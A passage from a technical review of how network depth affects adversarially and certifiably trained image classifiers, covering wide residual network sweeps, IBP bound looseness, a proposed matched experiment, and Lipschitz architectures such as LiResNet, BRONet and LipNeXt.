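Xie and Yuille argue that attacked images are harder to fit than clean ones, so a network deep enough for ordinary training is still too small for adversarial training. But their experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size, because every added block also adds weights. Their attack also pushes each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which makes it easier to resist than an attack that can pick any wrong class.

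Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used wide residual networks, which are named by layer count and width multiplier, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the channels of the basic design. Each cell in the table gives attack accuracy in percent, first with the CIFAR-10 training images alone and then with 500,000 extra images.

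| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 |

Increasing the depth from 28 to 46 layers adds between 0.75 and 1.46 points, depending on the width and the data. It also adds weights, raising the total at width 10 from 36 million to about 65 million.

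The fairest comparison is between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which take about the same time to train and have almost the same number of weights (roughly 147 and 146 million). WRN-46-15, the deeper and narrower network, is ahead by 0.96 points, or 0.66 with the extra images. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, or 0.25 with the extra images. If the larger networks vary as much, the first lead is about three standard deviations of the difference between two runs and the second is about two, so depth probably helps here, but not by much.

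Any effect of depth on clean accuracy is too small to see. Without extra data, going from 28 to 46 layers changed clean accuracy by +1.13, −0.18 and +0.35 points at the three widths, and the baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.20.

### The highest attack accuracies

Very deep networks have achieved some of the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy with a WRN-94-16. Depth was only one factor, as the network also has about 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct synthetic images.

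They also beat the previous best WRN-70-16 with a WRN-82-8, using the same amount of training computation. The new network scored 71.59% against 70.69%, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It is deeper and half as wide, but a smaller network costs less per image, so it could also train on more images. With high-quality synthetic data, the formula they use to choose network sizes reduces to

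$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $L$ is the expected loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training samples, and the other letters are fitted constants. Depth does not appear, so the formula predicts the same loss for any two networks of equal size, however their layers are arranged.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, published up to 2024. The most robust was a modified WRN-94-16, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. The modification, from *MeanSparse* (2024), changes the activations of an already trained network and adds no layers. On Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under 50 PGD steps from 76.36% to 78.21% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

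Wu, Song and colleagues came close with a different architecture, a vision transformer, which reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). They attribute much of this success to long training on synthetic images. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and relates them through attention instead of convolution, so its layers are not comparable with those of a WRN.

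### Trading width for depth

Adding layers does not help everywhere in a network. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 343 residual networks on CIFAR-10, with 16 to 70 layers. Each network had three stages of 2 to 11 blocks each. Across all 343, depth had no substantial correlation with robustness, and the placement of the blocks mattered more. At a given depth, the most robust networks had about twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the third, while the least robust had most of their blocks in the third.

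This result is compatible with the gains in the table above. Gowal and colleagues lengthened all three stages equally, whereas Huang and colleagues' collection mixes good and bad placements, and that mix can easily hide a gain of about one point.

Depth had a clearer effect when Huang and colleagues held computation fixed and traded width for depth. They measured the balance by

$$r_D=\frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks}+\text{sum of the three width multipliers}}$$

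This share is 12/(12 + 30), or about 0.29, for WRN-28-10 and about 0.41 for WRN-70-16. Robustness rose steadily up to a share of about 0.7 and then fell quickly, so with the same compute, these two standard networks would be more robust if they were deeper and narrower, up to that share.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *RobArch*, found a similar optimum on ImageNet for networks with about 26 million weights. They increased the number of blocks from 16 to 27, putting most of the new ones in the third of four stages and using fewer in the last. This raised clean accuracy from 56.09% to 57.35% and accuracy under ten PGD steps at 4/255 from 30.43% to 33.33%. Making the networks still deeper and narrower kept helping until training suddenly failed.

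This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. Peng and colleagues used a single-step attack in these training runs to save time. A network can learn to resist that one step but not several smaller ones, so its training accuracy jumps while its real robustness collapses. This can happen without great depth. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method on an 18-layer network collapsed in about half of its runs until a safeguard was added. The collapse in *RobArch* therefore doesn't establish a depth limit for adversarial training with stronger attacks. However, Huang and colleagues trained with ten PGD steps and still saw robustness fall in very deep, narrow networks, so single-step training is not the only problem.

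### A theory in which depth can hurt

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analyse how far a network's output moves when its input changes at random. For a small radius ε, they define

$$\mathcal P(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^\top(x-\hat x)\big\|_2$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point within an ℓ2 distance of ε from $x$. A larger value means a less stable network. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers, $m$ units per layer, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, initialised with the Kaiming method, they prove that $\mathcal P/\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times

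$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac od}$$

This grows with depth. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 units per layer, the expression is about 0.06 at five layers and 6.7 at ten. LeCun initialisation makes the initial weights smaller by a factor of √2, which multiplies the bound by $(1/\sqrt2)^{L-2}$ and eventually makes it shrink as the network gets deeper. In the same example, the expression still rises from about 0.02 at five layers to 0.42 at ten, then falls to 0.09 at twenty.

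The theory has limited relevance to adversarial training because it covers random changes to the input, not worst-case ones, and assumes "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. The result is also an upper bound, which may rise while the network stays stable. The benefit of LeCun initialisation is doubtful too. Its smaller weights make the output move less, but they also shrink the differences between logits, so the output may be just as easy to push across a decision boundary.

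### How the gap could change with depth

Suppose we deepen an adversarially trained network A and a certifiably trained network C in the same way. The difference between their headline figures is the robust gap plus C's certificate slack, so it can grow if either one grows, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Invented figures | 7 layers | 13 layers, if C is harder to certify | 13 layers, if C is less robust |
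|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy of A | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| Attack accuracy of C | 36% | 36% | 33% |
| Certified accuracy of C | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| Robust gap | 16 points | 17 points | 20 points |
| Certificate slack of C | 1 point | 4 points | 1 point |

In both cases, the headline difference grows from 17 to 21 points. Only the attack accuracy of network C distinguishes the two cases, and none of the certified depth sweeps reports it. The sweeps show that certified accuracy rises with depth at first and, with IBP, later falls, but they don't show how much of the change is slack.

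For IBP, a real loss of robustness seems more likely. IBP's attack and certified accuracies on CNN7 differ by at most 0.2 points, and in Mao and colleagues' sweep the bounds became tighter again beyond seven layers. If the two accuracies stay that close in deeper networks, nearly all of the fall in certified accuracy is a fall in robustness, and the robust gap widens. Methods that rely less on the bound could behave differently. CC-DIST's attack accuracy is already 6.2 points above its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and this difference could grow if extra layers make proofs harder.

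The effect of depth on the gap in clean accuracy is even less certain. Clean accuracy rose with depth in Wong and colleagues' small certified networks on MNIST and in Xie and Yuille's adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. The gap narrows only if certified training gains more from the added layers than adversarial training does, but MNIST and ImageNet are too different to compare the two gains.

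None of the studies discussed so far trained networks with both methods at several matched depths and reported their accuracies. Salman and colleagues came closest, using MNIST networks with two and nine hidden layers. The gap between the certified radius and the PGD radius grew far more with depth for adversarially trained networks than for certifiably trained ones, which suggests that certified training prevents most of the added looseness. But they used only ten images per network, too few to measure a gap in accuracy.

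### Why separate studies cannot be subtracted

The papers that report adversarial results differ from those that report certified results in almost everything that affects accuracy, so comparing results across the two sets would be unreliable.

| | Adversarial depth studies | Certified depth studies |
|---|---|---|
| Layers on CIFAR-10 | 16 to 70 | 3 to 13 in the widest sweep |
| Shortcuts | in all of the networks | in few of them |
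| Radius on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | mostly 2/255 |
| Main measure | attack accuracy on test images | certified accuracy, on training images in the widest sweep |

The ranges of depth do not even overlap, and several of the other differences matter more than depth does:

- Radius: between 2/255 and 8/255, CC-DIST's clean gap on CIFAR-10 grows from 6.7 to 23 points with no change in depth.
- Extra data: 500,000 additional images raised the attack accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 7.6 points, whereas 18 additional layers raised it by 1.2.
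- Parameter count: most depth studies let the number of weights grow with depth, and those that hold it fixed make the layers narrower, which loosens interval bounds.
- Residual connections: shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train, but each block also widens the intervals that IBP computes. The same change of architecture can therefore help one method and hinder the other.
- Attack and verifier: a weak attack overstates robust accuracy, and a verifier that runs out of time understates it.

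A weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robust accuracy. One of Xie and Yuille's networks, trained with a method that pairs the logits of clean and attacked images, kept 50.2% accuracy under 10 PGD steps but only 0.8% under 2,000. On the certified side, deeper networks may have more unstable neurons, which gives the verifier more cases to settle within the same time limit. If deeper networks are harder both to attack and to verify, the reported accuracy gap grows even when neither network's true robustness changes.

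### An experiment that would isolate depth

A matched experiment could use plain convolutional networks with 5, 7, 9, 13 and 17 layers on CIFAR-10. It would train each network adversarially, with IBP, and with a mixed loss such as CC-IBP, at perturbation radii of both 2/255 and 8/255. Every run would use the same training images and augmentation.

One series of networks would keep the width constant, and another the number of weights. An effect of depth that appears in both is unlikely to come from size or narrowness alone. A third series would add shortcuts to the first, to test whether the results hold for residual networks.

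Training length should not be fixed, because the methods need different amounts. Doubling training from 200 to 400 passes lowered the accuracy under attack of Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 by 0.64 points, while early IBP training took thousands of passes. It would be fairer to give every method the same number of tuning runs at every depth and to choose the settings on held-out images.

Every network, including the adversarially trained ones, would then be tested with AutoAttack and the same branch-and-bound verifier, with the same time limit. Images on which the verifier times out should be counted separately from those with a known adversarial example. Measuring clean, attack and certified accuracy on the training images would help distinguish underfitting from overfitting.

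The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary across random seeds. Measuring the change in the robust gap between two depths takes four networks, one for each training method at each depth. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.23 points for adversarial training, as in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, and 0.5 for certified training, the upper end of what Kaulen and colleagues found. The change in the gap then has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points with one seed per network and 0.25 with ten. Ten seeds would be enough to detect a change of one point.

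The experimenter could also separate loose bounds from poor optimisation by taking trained seven-layer networks and inserting layers that copy their input. Each deeper network computes the same function as the original, so any immediate change in the bound is due to the extra layers alone.

The two-input example shows what can happen. Its margin is $2.5-h_1-h_2$, with a true minimum of 0.5. Replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, which have the same values. The interval bound stays at −1.5. The fixed-slope dual, however, computes a range of [−1, 2] for each copied value and wrongly treats the new units as unstable, with a slope of ⅔. Its bound becomes

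$$J = 2.5-\tfrac43-\tfrac43-\tfrac23\approx-0.83$$

where the three subtracted terms come from the new units, the old units and the inputs. Before the copies, $J$ was −0.5.

The next step is to continue certified training from the copied weights and compare the resulting network with one of the same depth trained from random weights. Different outcomes would suggest different causes.

| Result in the deeper networks | Most likely cause |
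|---|---|
| The copies alone lower certified accuracy, and a tighter verifier restores it | loose bound |
| Training from random weights ends with a higher certified loss than training from the copies | poor optimisation |
| Both starts reach an equally low certified loss, but clean and attack accuracy fall even on training images | over-regularisation by the bound |
| Adversarially trained networks lose accuracy too | a difficulty with depth that is not specific to certified training |

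More than one of these could be true, and the answer may depend on the bound. With IBP, the copies leave the bound unchanged, so a higher certified loss in a deeper network suggests poor optimisation. With the fixed-slope dual, the copies can raise the loss before any further training, and the experiment would measure how much of that increase training can undo.

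## Deep networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The certificates discussed so far tend to get looser, or harder to train on, as a network gets deeper. IBP is the extreme case, since its tightness falls exponentially with depth in untrained networks. Depth could cause these problems for all certificates, or only for bounds that follow sets of values through the layers. Lipschitz networks offer a test because each layer limits how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs, which gives a certificate at any depth. In the October tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say this certificate takes less computation than any other guarantee currently known, since it needs a single forward pass.

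### A certified radius from the margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|_2\qquad\text{for all } x, x'$$

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the most that $f$ can stretch any distance. Distances are Euclidean (ℓ2), so a radius of 36/255, the usual test radius for these networks, limits the total change to an image. Within that radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 steps each.

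Suppose a change δ to the input moves the vector of logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The fastest way to close the margin between the top class and a rival is to lower one logit and raise the other equally. If the logits move a distance $r$ in this direction, each of the two changes by $r/\sqrt2$, so the margin shrinks by $\sqrt2\,r$. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

$$R(x)=\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

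where $y$ is the predicted class. With $L=1$, an image needs a margin of about 0.20 for a certificate at 36/255, and 1.41 for one at radius 1.

In the two-input example, with margin $2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the first layer stretches every distance by √2, the ReLUs stretch none, and the output weights (−1, −1) stretch distances by up to another √2. The margin can therefore change at most twice as fast as the input. It is 2.5 at the centre, which certifies a disc of radius 1.25. There is no extra √2 because the constant already applies to the margin. No larger disc can be certified, since the margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0). But the disc does not cover the square box of radius 1 used earlier, because the corners of the box are 1.41 from the centre.

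### Multiplying the layers

If one layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give a short proof. For $K$ layers,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K\circ\cdots\circ f_1)\;\le\;L_1L_2\cdots L_K$$

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the network's bound, which is the product of these constants, is also at most 1 at any depth. With 20 layers of constant 1.2, the bound is $1.2^{20}\approx 38$, and the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255 rises from 0.20 to about 7.7.

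A smaller bound does not by itself give larger certified radii, though. Dividing the weights of each of those 20 layers by 1.2, and adjusting the biases to match, lowers the bound from 38 to 1. In a ReLU network it also makes every margin 38 times smaller, so the certified radii stay the same. *LiST* (2026) uses the same equivalence when it treats dividing the logits by a constant as a change to $L$. A limit of 1 stops training from raising margins just by enlarging the weights. The quality of the certificate depends on how close the network's true Lipschitz constant is to the bound.

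When every layer is an orthogonal matrix, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants equals the network's true Lipschitz constant, because orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector. Dividing the matrix repeated in the earlier interval example by √2 makes it orthogonal. For a network of ten such layers, the product bound and the true constant are both 1, but IBP's output intervals are 32 times too wide.

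For other layers with constant 1, the product of the constants can be a very loose bound. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and divides the second by 10, and the next layer divides the first by 10 and keeps the second. Each layer has constant 1, but the pair shrinks everything tenfold. After ten pairs, the true constant is $10^{-10}$ and the bound is still 1.

### How depth can still do harm

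This shrinkage also weakens training. If every layer reduces its signal by 10%, about 12% is left after 20 layers and roughly a millionth after 128. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers.

ReLUs add to the problem because they output zero for every negative input. The function $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never increases the distance between two inputs, but its two weight layers each have Lipschitz constant √2, so the product bound is 2. If each layer's constant can be at most 1, the same network can only produce $|x|/2$. Lipschitz networks therefore often use MinMax, which replaces a pair of values with the larger and the smaller of the two. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length.

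The constraint also limits how well a network can fit its data. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) bound the capacity of a Lipschitz network by a quantity that is proportional to $L$ and does not include depth. They argue that such a network cannot give every training image a large margin, and their loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already large. Limited capacity may not be the whole explanation. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1. As with IBP, suitable weights may exist that training does not find.

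Finally, a network's true sensitivity may be well below the bound. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and even that constant measures the steepest slope over all inputs, which may occur far from the image in question. Lai and colleagues' medium-sized network, BRONet-M, shows how much this gap can matter on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certificate slack |
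|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

### LiResNet and BRONet

The product bound works poorly for ordinary residual blocks. A block that computes $x+g(x)$ has a bound of $1+L_g$, which is exact only if $x$ and $g(x)$ can fully reinforce each other. If $g(x)=-x/2$, the block halves every distance, but its bound is 1.5. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* by making $g$ a single convolution and moving the nonlinearity outside the block. The block is then linear, and an iterative method can estimate its Lipschitz constant directly.

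The table compares the resulting network, LiResNet, to plain and ordinary residual networks with 256 channels, all trained with the same loss. It gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | Plain | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9% / 64.0% | 74.2% / 60.3% | 79.9% / 65.5% |
| 12 | 72.5% / 59.2% | 74.0% / 60.0% | 80.4% / 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 73.9% / 60.1% | 81.0% / 66.6% |

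A Lipschitz certificate alone does not stop certified accuracy from falling as a network gets deeper, since the plain network lost almost five points between 6 and 12 blocks. LiResNet kept improving to 66.9% at 30 blocks and stayed there at 36. On Tiny ImageNet, it peaked at 30.7% with 24 blocks and fell to 30.4% with 36.

Each layer's Lipschitz constant can vary in these networks, and the loss penalises the product of the constants by raising each rival class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. Raising the logit by ε times the Lipschitz bound on the margin between that class and the true class would give a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, much like using −$J$ in dual training. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that this restricts the network too much. Their loss, EMMA, replaces ε with the radius already certified for that image and rival class, up to ε. Networks train better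 with EMMA, but it can fall below the worst-case loss while an image is uncertified.

BRONet, from Lai and colleagues, uses orthogonal convolutions for most of its layers. Each weight matrix has the form $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which reverses some directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Lai and colleagues varied depth in a simpler network built from these layers. In the widest version, certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 was 36.2% with 5 layers, 36.7% with 10, 36.6% with 15 and 36.5% with 20. Orthogonal layers seem to have prevented the collapse seen in the plain networks, but the extra depth barely improved certified accuracy.

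### LipNeXt

The largest networks of this kind come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*. Each LipNeXt layer adds a learned value for each image position, which leaves distances unchanged, and then does the following:

1. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels at every position.
2. A quarter of the channels shift by one position, split evenly between the four directions.
3. The inverse of the first matrix undoes the mixing, and a second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again.
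4. Three quarters of the channels have their values replaced with absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts replace convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges, it preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix $X$ by $\exp(A)$, where $A^\top=-A$. This exponential is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation. Training steps are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually accurate enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so once per pass through the data the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

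On ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for the two radii. Each cell gives clean and certified accuracy.

| Network | Generated training images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
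| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the larger LipNeXt certifies 8.2 points more than LiResNet. At radius 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has just 86 million parameters. Both LipNeXt networks have 32 layers, so the difference between them comes from width.

The evidence on depth comes from three smaller sweeps on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1. In the first, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. The other two vary depth, one at a fixed width and the other at a fixed number of parameters. The cells again give clean and certified accuracy.

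| Layers | Width fixed at 2,048 | About 1 billion parameters | Width at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% / 22.4% | 49.5% / 28.6% | 8,192 |
| 16 | 43.5% / 24.7% | 50.4% / 29.2% | 5,792 |
| 32 | 45.8% / 26.2% | 51.7% / 30.0% | 4,096 |
| 64 | 47.0% / 26.9% | 51.2% / 29.6% | 2,896 |
| 128 | 47.5% / 26.8% | 50.1% / 28.9% | 2,048 |

At fixed width, certified accuracy rises up to 64 layers, far beyond the seven-layer peak found with IBP, and barely changes between 64 and 128. Clean accuracy rises throughout. Each doubling of depth also doubles the number of parameters, so size may explain part of the gain. Extra parameters seem to help more when they add width than when they add depth. Quadrupling the size of the 32-layer network of width 2,048 raises certified accuracy by 3.8 points when the layers are made wider, but by only 0.6 when more layers are added.

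The fixed budget removes the effect of size, and the 32-layer network then does best on both measures. However, the network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in both columns, with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson do not explain this difference, which is larger than the range of the fixed-budget results. The training settings may have differed between the sweeps. The ranking within the fixed-budget column may still be right, but a lead of 0.4 points over 64 layers is weak evidence that 32 layers is the best depth.

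Shallow LipNeXt networks also have a limitation unrelated to certification. Information moves only one position per layer, so eight layers cannot combine distant parts of an image before the final pooling. Some of the early gain from depth probably comes from easing this limitation.

The guarantees also depend on numerical accuracy. Brau and colleagues point out that the iterative method used for networks like LiResNet approaches the true constant from below. Stopping early can therefore underestimate the constant and overstate the certified radius. LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision, so its constant of 1 depends on the accuracy of the calculations that maintain it.

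### Why this does not repair the dual bound

Certified accuracy can therefore keep increasing as networks deepen to dozens of layers, at least when the layers are designed for the purpose. This result does not carry over to networks trained on a dual bound, because the certificate here comes from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants and doesn't require choosing dual multipliers or tightening triangle relaxations of ReLUs.

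Most of these certificates, though not SortNet's, cover ℓ2 changes, while most of the dual and IBP results concern ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 box of ℓ∞ radius 2/255 has corners at an ℓ2 distance of 111/255. BRONet-L, the larger version of BRONet, certifies 42.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, and a ball of that radius contains a box only slightly smaller than the 2/255 one. AD-CERT, the IBP-based distillation method, certifies 65.1% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. Yet the two networks are almost equally robust under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 2/255, with 68.8% for BRONet-L and 68.4% for AD-CERT. BRONet-L's low certified accuracy is mostly due to the mismatch between the ℓ2 ball it certifies and the ℓ∞ box.

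Adding orthogonal layers to an IBP-trained network would not solve the problem either. IBP is tight when positive and negative paths do not cancel, but an orthogonal matrix usually needs such cancellation to preserve lengths. The only orthogonal matrices without negative entries are permutations, which just reorder their inputs.

Like the IBP sweeps, these depth sweeps do not measure the accuracy gap, because none of them reports attack accuracy or includes an adversarially trained network of the same depth.
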